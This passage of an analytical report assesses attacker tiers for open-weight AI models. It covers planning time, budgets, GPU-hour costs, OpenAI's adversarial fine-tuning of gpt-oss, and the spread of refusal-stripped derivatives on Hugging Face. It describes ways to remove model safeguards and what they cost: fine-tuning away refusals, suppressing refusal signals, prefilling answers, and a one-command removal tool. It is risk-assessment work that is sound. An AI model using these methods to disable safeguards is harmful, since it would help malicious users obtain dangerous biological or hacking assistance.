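Zhang reproduces these groups correctly but gives the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the cases, as 20 to about 95 days. That range covers only the second quarter of the cases. The middle half runs from about 20 to about 285 days, so its upper end is three times as high as Zhang states. Zhang also describes the 272 incidents with usable dates as a subset of 1,360 cases, which would make them a fifth of the total. In the original, 1,360 is the number of court cases, which involved 563 incidents, so the researchers had usable dates for almost half of the incidents.

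The mistake makes terrorists' planning look shorter than it was. Smith and colleagues found a median planning time of 108 days. The mean was higher, at about 310 days, because a few plots took years. Zhang's highest time tier starts at six months, which falls inside the third group, so between 24% and 48% of these incidents belong in the top tier. Only about 5% belong in the lowest, which is for attackers who plan for less than a day. Zhang includes the shortest tiers because AI may speed attacks up. This forecast may prove right, but the past cases give little reason to divide the first week so finely and leave everything beyond six months in one tier.

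The overall figures also depend on which groups are in the database. Half of the incidents by environmental extremists took 20 days or less to plan, while more than half of those by far-left groups took at least 286 days. None of the incidents linked to Islamic State took that long. Zhang uses the combined distribution as a stand-in for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, although the database covers terrorism in general and nearly a quarter of its incidents are environmental. Based on the weapon used, Smith and colleagues rated 96% of the environmental incidents among the least sophisticated. A biological attack would presumably be more like the incidents that took longest to prepare.

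Planning time also overstates effort. In the same data, 44% of all preparatory acts took place in the last month before the incident, and two thirds in the last ninety days. An attacker who plans for six months may do very little in the first three. Giving test participants six months of full-time work would therefore exceed what most of these plotters did, while one intensive month might come fairly close.

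In another respect the measure is too short, because it leaves out years of study or professional training before the attacker starts preparing. START (2016), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, used the same database and counted from the first identified preparatory act to the planned date of the attack. If a microbiologist had worked in laboratories for a decade before that act, those years would not be counted.

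START also found that terrorists who planned for a shorter time were more likely to succeed, which complicates any scale that treats more time as a sign of a more capable attacker. Quick attacks may have succeeded more often partly because they were simple. Environmental extremists, for example, planned briefly, used basic weapons and succeeded 78% of the time. Longer plots may also have given the police more chances to notice them. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home is less likely to be noticed, so extra months probably help this attacker more than they helped the people in the database.

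### How long intruders stay hidden

Zhang's second source for time is a 2026 report by the security company Mandiant, based on about 500,000 hours of investigating break-ins. It covers dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. According to Zhang, dwell time was up to a week in 42% of intrusions, 8 to 30 days in 20%, 31 days to six months in 27%, and longer in about 12%.

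Mandiant's categories change at a week, a month and six months, and three of Zhang's four time boundaries fall at the same points. The boundaries may therefore reflect Mandiant's grouping more than any gap between kinds of attacker. They match the terrorism data less well, since its quartiles fall at about 20, 95 and 285 days.

Up to 42% of the intrusions would fit Zhang's two shortest tiers, compared with fewer than 20% of the terrorist plots. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases, and this probably explains much of the difference. The terrorism figures measure preparation and stop at the attack. Dwell time starts once the attacker has broken in, so it leaves out the weeks or months spent choosing a target and preparing tools.

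Dwell time is also a poor measure of an attacker's patience, partly because it depends on the defender. A good security team may catch even a skilled intruder quickly, while a careless one may last a year in a network that nobody watches. Criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom deliberately end their own dwell time by revealing the intrusion.

Neither source measures the time an attacker would spend on a model. That work involves collecting data, training, testing the result and starting again, which differs from the work either source covers. There is no record of real attackers doing it, so a median can't be calculated. For now, an assessor would do better to estimate how long each step takes an engineer of the relevant skill, and to use the historical figures only to check that real attackers have been willing to spend that much time in total.

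### How many people take part

The tiers for organisational capacity are based on Kilberg's 2012 model of terrorist groups, which distinguishes four structures by whether a group has leaders, specialised roles and a central command. Kilberg applied the model to 254 cases between 1970 and 2007, which is reasonable evidence that groups differ in these ways. But Zhang doesn't say where the headcounts of 4, 12, 30 and 100 come from, and the highest tier has no equivalent in Kilberg's model.

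The US court data offer a check on the lower end of the tiers. Among the 393 incidents for which Smith and colleagues knew the number of offenders, one person acted alone in 37%, two or three acted together in 40%, and four or more took part in 23%. More than three quarters of the incidents would fall in Zhang's lowest tier, which goes up to four people, leaving less than a quarter for the four tiers above it.

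Large organisations are rare but can do far more harm, so the uneven distribution of group sizes is not a reason to move the tier boundaries. Zhang cites research that links a terrorist group's size and connections to how many people it kills. Judging by these numbers, though, a test with one to three participants appears to represent most known domestic attackers, and the distinction between 12 and 30 people will probably seldom matter in practice.

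Headcount is also a weak measure of a group's ability to fine-tune a model, because the figures from past cases include everyone involved in an attack. A group of forty with one machine-learning engineer can train a model about as well as that engineer could alone, although the others can help collect data and check answers.

### States

None of the operations that Zhang uses to anchor the money tiers was run by a state. The highest tier is meant to reflect "nation-state and near-state-level capabilities", but its one historical example, Aum Shinrikyo, was a religious sect.

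RAND's figures for state hacking cover whole programmes. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and $2.6 billion more for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. According to press reports, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A hundred OC4 operations a year at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, so the American budget is large enough to make RAND's description of a leading cyber power plausible. This is weak evidence, because the totals don't include the cost of individual operations and they cover hacking, not weapons laboratories or model training.

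Even an accurate cost per operation would mislead. As RAND notes, one more attack costs a state far less than the tools behind it did. Similarly, a state laboratory with a thousand H100 chips, at roughly $40,000 each, owns about $40 million of equipment, but a month of training might add only electricity and a few salaries to its spending. That could put the project in the same budget tier as a criminal gang's. Zhang's separate rating for infrastructure helps, because the laboratory would score highly on it whatever the project's budget. An assessor who uses only the budget thresholds would have to count what it would cost the state to rent the chips.

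This gap in the evidence is hard to close because state operations are secret, a problem RAND warns about. More research on terrorist finance would make the budget boundaries between the lower tiers more precise, but it wouldn't show how much a well-run government programme spends.

### What each budget buys in computing

For malicious fine-tuning, it is more useful to ask how much training a given sum buys than how much past attackers spent. Training is usually measured in GPU-hours, each being one hour's use of one chip.

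Rental prices vary by provider and contract, so the conversion below assumes $2 per hour for an H100. This seems a sensible order of magnitude, because a $40,000 chip in constant use for four years (35,040 hours) costs about $1.14 an hour, excluding electricity, the rest of the server and the owner's profit. At $4 an hour, every figure below would halve.

| Budget | Calculation | H100-hours | For example |
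|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 2 | 500 | One eight-chip server for 2.6 days |
| $10,000 | 10,000 ÷ 2 | 5,000 | One server for 26 days |
| $50,000 | 50,000 ÷ 2 | 25,000 | Eight servers for 16 days |
| $1 million | 1,000,000 ÷ 2 | 500,000 | 64 servers for 41 days |
| $10 million | 10,000,000 ÷ 2 | 5,000,000 | 640 servers for 41 days |

The resources at the lowest line are enough to remove refusals from many models. Removing them from Llama 2-Chat 70B for $200 would have taken at most 100 hours at this price. The same resources are enough for light training, with methods such as LoRA, of a model that fits on one server.

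With $10,000 to $50,000, an attacker can fully fine-tune small models, make mistakes and try again. Larger models become practical towards the upper end, at least for short runs. Between $50,000 and $1 million, an attacker can afford long runs on large models and can start to use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This is expensive because the model has to generate many attempts. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning, of the kind Wallace and colleagues simulated, between $1 million and $10 million. These matches are approximate because the cost depends on model size and the amount of data as well as the method.

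The $1,000 and $1 million lines seem to divide attackers usefully. Attackers with less than $1,000 can mostly only unlock what a model already knows, while those with more than $1 million can pay for a serious attempt to teach it more. The $50,000 line is harder to defend on these grounds, because no training method becomes possible at $50,000 that wasn't already possible at $30,000.

Whether an attacker rents or buys hardware can matter more than where the boundary between tiers is drawn. Zhang's example for the $50,000 to $1 million tier is buying a dedicated cluster to fine-tune open-weight models. At $40,000 a chip, $50,000 buys one H100 and $1 million buys 25. The eighteen chips needed just to hold the weights of Kimi K3 would cost $720,000, close to the top of the tier. Renting them would cost $36 an hour, so an attacker in the lowest tier could use the same chips for a day. A day isn't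 long enough to do much training, though, and training needs more memory than holding the weights does.

Few attackers could spend their whole budget on computing. Conti spent its $6 million on salaries and services as well as tools, and a team that adds skills to a model also has to pay for data and for people who can judge the answers. If an attacker spends half of a $1 million budget on staff, enough is left for 250,000 GPU-hours. A hobbyist who works unpaid can spend nearly everything on computing, which narrows the gap with better-funded attackers.

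An attacker who doesn't train the model can spend the money on more attempts. According to Zhang, a million tokens of output from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, cost $3 in April 2026. At that price, $1,000 buys about 333 million tokens (word fragments), or some 250 million words at RAND's ratio of about four tokens to three words. Even the lowest money tier therefore allows far more attempts than a tester would normally run, provided the attacker can tell which ones succeeded.

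### How falling prices move the lines

If a tier boundary is set in dollars, the amount of training it represents changes with the price of compute. If the rent for an H100 fell from $2 to $1 an hour, $50,000 would buy 50,000 hours instead of 25,000. A job that had cost $100,000 would then cost $50,000, which would put it at the edge of the tier below even though attackers had no more money or skill than before.

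Better methods have the same effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report an eight-month halving time, which means the compute a job needs falls by almost two thirds each year. The table applies this rate to a job that takes 500,000 H100-hours today. The last column also assumes, for illustration, that rental prices halve every three years.

| Years from now | Cost with better methods only | Cost with better methods and cheaper rents |
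|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $354,000 | $281,000 |
| 2 | $125,000 | $79,000 |
| 3 | $44,000 | $22,000 |

Either way, a job at the top of Zhang's third money tier falls into the second within three years. This result depends on how fast costs fall, and fine-tuning costs may fall more slowly. If costs halved only every two years, the same twenty-fold fall would take more than eight years. Attackers may also prefer each year's newest model, and if new models keep getting larger, the cost of fine-tuning the latest one could stay level or rise.

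Other costs, such as a laboratory bench or a chemist's salary, don't halve every eight months and will probably rise with inflation. Zhang adjusts the cost of past attacks upwards to 2026 dollars for that reason, which is right for sarin but wrong for computing. Because one dollar figure can't track both, an assessor could state GPU-hours for the model and money for everything else, and give the date and hourly price used to convert between GPU-hours and dollars. The GPU-hours would still need revising as methods improve, but a reader could see which part of the estimate was out of date.

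The drift matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the same weights stay available while the cost of modifying them falls. If the eight-month rate holds, an attacker with $50,000 three years after a model's release will be able to do what costs about $1.1 million on release day (50,000 × 2^4.5). A developer's test that spends only $50,000 on computing would measure what that attacker could do in the first few months.

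## Which tiers have published tests simulated?

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI simulated an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. Other researchers have simulated weaker attackers, often on much smaller models.

### The attacker in OpenAI's study

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would change the model first. They tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the level of concern and extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

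OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has a strong training system, can collect data from the harmful field and has a large computing budget. The paper gives "7 figures USD in GPU hours" as an example, or $1 million to just under $10 million. This is the attacker's assumed budget, not a record of what OpenAI spent. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a great deal of further training on it.

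Computing costs alone don't explain why the attacker can't train a model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could pay for only about a quarter of that, but one with $5 million could pay for all of it. The attacker with $5 million would still need to cover failed experiments, data and salaries, and would need people who know how to train such a model. At the upper end of the budget, the scenario therefore assumes that the attacker is limited more by expertise than by computing power.

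The testers also had something this attacker would lack, since they used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI built for its own reasoning models. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues don't set a headcount or a deadline, so the attacker fits only loosely into the existing tier schemes:

| Scheme | Nearest place | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | OC4, by budget | RAND rates skill at stealing weights, not at training models |
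| STIX and the Defense Science Board | None | Both rate hacking skill, which the study doesn't specify |
| Tse and colleagues | Between a professional team and a well-resourced actor | The methods suit a professional team, but the private data and computing are closer to a developer's |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | High grade for customising models | The biology grade is unclear, and the attacker could be one person or a group |
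| Zhang | S4 for technical skill, F4 for money | The attacker has no stated headcount or time limit |
| Meta | Well-resourced group of high-skilled actors | Meta gives no figures to compare |

By the usual labels, this is a strong organised group or a modest state programme.

The person who trains the model may also differ from the person who uses it. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The biology test therefore combines an expert trainer with a novice user, which makes sense if the trainer passes the model on. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who automate their own operations, so the trainer and the user could easily be the same group.

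### What the training added in biology

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to research biology questions with a web browser, using public question sets, unpublished OpenAI data and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for the model to find.

They used four main tests. The expert scores and most of the results below come from the paper, with some details from the model card.

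| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
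| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The first row shows that a test of the released model can miss knowledge that the model has but refuses to share. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, although it already had much of the relevant knowledge.

OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so o3 was the main comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. Those results are for a version slightly earlier than the release. OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, and there o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge too. A one-point difference in either direction means little, because the margin of error on some of the tests is several points.

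Compared with other open-weight models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, its differences from Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking were within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead of all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so was gpt-oss before the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, in which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI says the model was less reliable and less thorough than o3 across SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing.

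Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. The results also don't show how capable a well-funded attacker could have made Kimi K2.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Weaker attackers can get both, since they can download a copy with refusals removed and the released gpt-oss can already browse. For this model, a budget of millions may therefore have bought only a little more than a hobbyist could get.

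OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would count as High. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method before the release, noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The exception was ProtocolQA, so a model's rating seemed to depend heavily on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds in advance but didn't share them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below the experts on some tests, but not how close it came to OpenAI's threshold for High.

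### Why the hacking score barely moved

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with security tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions. They then tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training and on five simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out a whole attack.

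The trained model improved slightly on the professional challenges, but by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the model scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the simulated attacks without hints.

The changes that had helped in biology didn't help with hacking. The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising ideas. The model had already had extensive training in these skills before the experiment.

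Wallace and colleagues also trained it on successful solutions by a stronger model and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additional methods raised the score by more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

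share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts differ from one another. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. With an α of 0.5, 367 attempts would help only as much as about 19 independent ones.

They estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would risk detection with each failure. Two groups with the same money and skill could therefore get different amounts of help from the same model, depending on whether they need to stay hidden.

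### Tests that stand for weaker attackers

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss in ways that represent less capable attackers. An ordinary user might paste a known jailbreak into the prompt. When OpenAI tried this on the released gpt-oss-120b, 97.9% to 99.3% of the answers were safe, depending on the subject. A hobbyist might use a copy that no longer refuses requests, and Wallace and colleagues tested such a copy separately from the fully trained models. Their copy may be better than one a hobbyist would make, because they used OpenAI's training system and checked that the copy kept its abilities.

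The jailbreak result covers only part of what people can do without training a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests attacks by people who run a model on their own machine without changing its weights. They can write the model's standing instructions and the opening words of its answer, or suppress the internal signals associated with refusing. Writing the text takes roughly the skill of an ordinary user, while suppressing the signals takes more technical knowledge unless someone has packaged the method as a tool.

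The study covers Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. SafeLM's developers built safety into its early training, and the Llama version has a safeguard meant to make it lose its abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The models gave harmful answers substantially more often under these attacks, all of which require fewer resources than fine-tuning. Even safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning were brittle.

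A developer who tests a safeguard only against fine-tuning may report that it held when a strong attacker could still defeat it with the method that needs fewer resources. The three models have only about 1 to 9 billion weights, against 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. The study also measures only whether the models give harmful answers, not whether those answers would help anyone cause harm.

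*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tests a different kind of safeguard, which is filtering material about biological threats out of the data before training a model. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the safeguard withstood thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. However, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Of these tests, supplying the model with documents comes closest to simulating a weapons programme that has no team to train models.

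The fine-tuning in that study costs tens of dollars for thousands of steps, which is within the budgets of Zhang's lowest tier and RAND's OC1, even though it sounds like a test against a strong attacker. Finding suitable training data could be harder than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Studies also measure an attacker's effort in different units, including steps, tokens and computing, so it is hard to tell whether two of them simulated the same tier.

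The people who invent a safeguard may also test it too gently. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a safeguard survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack safeguards added after the main training, even the best last only several hundred steps. One step usually uses several examples, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

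Filtering didn't work as well for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering may explain why the two studies disagree. Halving the data is also a much milder measure than trying to remove it.

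### Have other developers run such tests?

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models or families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5, and for six image and video generators. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by tampering with its model. They caution that a developer may have run such tests without publishing them.

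The survey covers language models chosen from download figures in October 2025. GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 4 and MiMo V2.6 came out later, so the survey does not show whether their developers simulated an attacker.

OpenAI's result can't replace tests of those models. It compares gpt-oss with models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved since. Kimi K3's files are also about 21 times as large as those of gpt-oss-120b, so the same budget would probably buy much less training. OpenAI gives the file size of gpt-oss-120b as 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to run on one 80-gigabyte chip.

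### Does a test at the top tier cover everyone below it?

If an attacker with millions of dollars can't make a model dangerous, developers can conclude that a weaker attacker can't either, but only if two conditions hold. This inference would save them a lot of work. Wallace and colleagues reason partly in this way when they write that their expert-built datasets help them estimate an upper bound on how much the model could help novices.

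The first is that the stronger attacker has everything the weaker one has. The stronger attacker's best possible result is then at least as good as the weaker attacker's, because the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one.

The second condition is that the testers used those resources well. A test shows what one team achieved, which may be less than what was possible. Suppose a score of 50 would make a model dangerous, a perfect attacker with $5 million could reach 60, and a clever attacker with $5,000 could reach 52. If the testers spend $5 million and reach only 45, they will wrongly report that the model is safe from both attackers.

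The gpt-oss study only partly meets the first condition. OpenAI's testers had more computing power and better training tools than nearly any attacker, but some weaker attackers could have data that the testers lacked. For instance, the testers' hacking exercises included no real flaws unknown to the software's makers, whereas a small criminal group might have several. A biologist working alone might have years of unpublished notes on failed experiments.

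Testers also have less time than attackers. METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, while someone who downloads the model can work on it for years. Thousands of people can try different ideas at once. Most will have less skill than OpenAI's researchers, but only one has to find and publish something the researchers missed.

On the second condition, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools basic. They mostly used reinforcement learning and didn't train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, although they think this could have added more capability. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds, since better tools or methods could raise them. It also declined a reviewer's advice to generate several answers in every test and keep the best one, because it expected limited gains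 from rerunning all the tests.

METR made 17 recommendations and counts eight as implemented and a ninth as partly addressed. The changes included more training on protocol errors and clearer assumptions about attackers with few resources. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions.

The hacking result is still fairly convincing for mid-2025. Several different methods all failed to raise the score by much, which would be surprising if a hobbyist could easily have done better. The biology result is less convincing, because the model gained more from the extra training and the testers did not try an obvious source of further knowledge.

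Even a perfect test at the top tier would cover the lower tiers only if the simulated attacker failed. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI would still have needed a test with a smaller budget to find out whether someone with $500 could also make the model dangerous.

The test also leaves out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and METR notes that it wasn't asked to consider them. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but a malicious person could download the weights.

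OpenAI says developers should test "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could modify a model. A few cheap tests alongside the expensive one would cover much of that range, from jailbreaks on the released model to a training run by one engineer with a few thousand dollars. If the model scored higher in any cheap test than in the expensive one, the assessor would know the testers had used their resources badly.

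None of the tests discussed here simulates a single engineer with a small budget and a free choice of method, or a group of expert biologists or hackers with several months to use the modified model.

| Test | Tier simulated | Resources granted | Tiers left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, full fine-tuning of gpt-oss | Strong organised group or modest state programme | OpenAI's training system and data, browser, terminal, assumed computing budget of at least $1 million | Developers who could train such a model from scratch, and states with secret data |
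| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss without refusals | Hobbyist with a good modified copy | Refusal removal with OpenAI's training system | Anyone who adds new skills |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks on the released gpt-oss | Ordinary user | Known jailbreak prompts | Anyone who changes the weights |
| *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* | Ordinary user to skilled developer | Control of prompts, opening words and internal signals on three small models | Anyone who trains the model |
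| O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning of filtered models | Hobbyist, by computing cost | Thousands of training steps | Teams with large computing budgets |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models with documents | User with specialist literature and no training skill | A relevant textbook or scientific paper | Experts with secret data and a laboratory |

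## Do the tiers stay separate when modified models are shared and AI does part of the work?

Each of these tests measures what one attacker could do with their own skills and equipment. Real attackers can also use other people's work. A professional team may publish a modified model that a hobbyist downloads the same evening, and an AI system may do engineering that the hobbyist can't. The more often this happens, the less an assessor can infer about what hobbyists can do from their own resources.

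### One person modifies, another uses

Tse and colleagues sort actors into four types, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors, and argue that the interaction between the types matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result as a modified derivative (a changed copy of a released model). Ordinary users can then run it without doing any of the difficult work. The developer can't prevent this by choosing its users, because a release gives the weights to all four types at once.

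For refusal removal, the argument now holds even without the professional team. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of modified models on the hosting site Hugging Face, dates the change to November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to one command. Until then, people needed a working knowledge of the internals of language models to remove refusals. The number of newly modified models published each month rose from about 89 before the tool appeared to about 338 afterwards, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

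The head of an AI security company says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that this was once a job for senior staff at a leading laboratory, but anyone can now do it on a $400 laptop. The laptop claim is probably true only of small models, since a cheap laptop has too little memory for large ones.

### How many modified copies are there?

10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Both figures are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of February 2026, so fewer than one in 200 held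 a model with its safeguards removed.

Downloads are harder to interpret. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked 43.1 million downloads of 8,608 modified models up to September 2025. One popular unmodified model of modest size had 38.4 million. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts downloads of about 1,500 leading open models at more than 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. The periods don't match, but modified copies seem to get one or two downloads for every hundred downloads of the leading models.

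That is still a lot of downloads, but it doesn't mean 43 million people downloaded the models. Hugging Face doesn't publish counts per user, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it every time. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models were probably meant for writing fiction.

Not every modified copy works as advertised, either. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. A user who picks a copy at random may therefore get a worse model than a competent team would make, but users can try several copies in an afternoon.

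Modified copies can appear soon after a release. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have stripped large open-weight models of their safeguards within days. One account in 10a Labs' survey covered 72 model families in 79 days. There is less evidence for the very largest models. Researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but Hadley reports that in July 2026 it wasn't publicly known whether this would work on the newest models of that size. He adds that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse.

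Taking a copy down has a limited effect once others have repackaged it. In one case, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says those models persist in other people's copies, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 were still available.

### What the user gets with the file

To account for sharing, an assessor needs two attacker profiles, one for the person who modifies the model and one for the person who uses it. There may be other people in between. Only 24% of the accounts that removed safeguards also repackaged models for others. Other developers had built 1,643 applications around such models, and 10a Labs classified a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. Some of the 1,643 run as chatbots inside a messaging service, so the people using them may never have handled a model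 file.

The table covers the six attributes Zhang uses to describe an attacker, assuming the modifier has published the finished weights and gives the user no other help.

| Attribute | What the user gets from the modifier | What the user still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | The result of the modifier's training work | The skill to repair the model or retrain it for another purpose |
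| Domain knowledge | Any written knowledge added in training | Laboratory practice, and the judgement to notice wrong answers |
| Organisational capacity | The labour that went into the data and the training | People to carry out the attack |
| Infrastructure | The benefit of the modifier's chips | A machine that can run the model, and any laboratory |
| Money | A training run that someone else has paid for | The cost of running the model, and of materials and equipment |
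| Time | The months spent on training | The months needed to prepare the attack |

METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model for its own research. If the start-up spent $2 million on a small model and published the new weights, a student with a gaming computer could run a model that cost 200 times a $10,000 budget to make. The student would still have no laboratory and wouldn't know why a cell culture had died.

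So far, though, almost all the shared modifications that researchers have documented remove refusals rather than add skill. The malicious applications that 10a Labs examined most closely were ordinary programs built around widely shared models, and their developers had supplied the harmful part through prompts and tools instead of further training. Casper and colleagues mention research that has identified variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, so added skill is sometimes shared, but nobody seems to have counted such models or compared their abilities with those of the originals. Added skill is as easy to share as refusal removal, since both are changes to the weights, but it is rarer because it takes far more resources to produce.

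Hobbyists might reduce that cost by each training a model in one skill and then combining the models, which Chan and colleagues say may be cheaper than one person training everything. They cite experiments that combined a model trained on a language with a model trained on a task to get one that could do the task in that language. 10a Labs found 547 merged models in its survey. However, Chan and colleagues described merging models with expert skill in different fields into one broadly capable model as highly speculative, and the survey's count doesn't show that anyone has since done it.

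### When the model is too large to run at home

Tse and colleagues say that the risk from the largest models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, and also that ordinary users can run a team's derivative. These claims are compatible because they apply to models of different sizes. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a good laptop or a home graphics card, so the user needs almost nothing else. Most people who downloaded a derivative of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would be unable to run it.

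Hadley calls this a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and users can get around it in two ways. They can rent the hardware, which costs about $36 an hour for Kimi K3, so money is less of an obstacle than knowing how to run one model across several servers. Or they can buy access from someone else who runs the modified model, which requires only an account.

Hosting of this kind was rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one modified model among the 529 on a large marketplace for AI services. However, 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to several models without safeguards, one for $0.20 per million input tokens. Hosting matters to defenders because a host, unlike someone who offers a model for download, can see what customers ask and close their accounts. Hadley wants hosts to check customers who run stripped models at scale, but a host in a country that tolerates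 the business might not check them.

### Who would publish a modified model?

The tiers merge only as far as people who modify models are willing to share them, and hobbyists clearly are. Sokhansanj concluded from repository names that individuals and small teams run most of the accounts that provide modified models, and 61% of the producers in 10a Labs' survey had published only one. Some have political reasons for sharing. The developer of the one-command tool told NPR that he objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable. Others seem to enjoy providing a service, such as the group that repackages models on request and has about 3,000 discussions in its public queue.

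Companies also publish models. The company that sells access to modified models commissioned one from a hobbyist, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of it. Publishing a model can bring a business customers and publicity, and a start-up may publish a specialised scientific model without considering misuse.

A criminal group has less reason to give away a model it has modified, since it could use or sell the model instead. But a buyer who has the file can copy it, so a model sold to fifty customers may not stay private for long.

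A state weapons programme would probably keep its model secret. Publication would help rival states and the government's own enemies as much as anybody else, and foreign analysts could question the model to find out what the programme was working on. A government that wants to cause disorder abroad might still publish its model, or an employee might leak the weights. But an assessor can reasonably expect hobbyists to receive models made by other hobbyists and some companies, not those made by states.

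### Does AI help move people into a higher tier?

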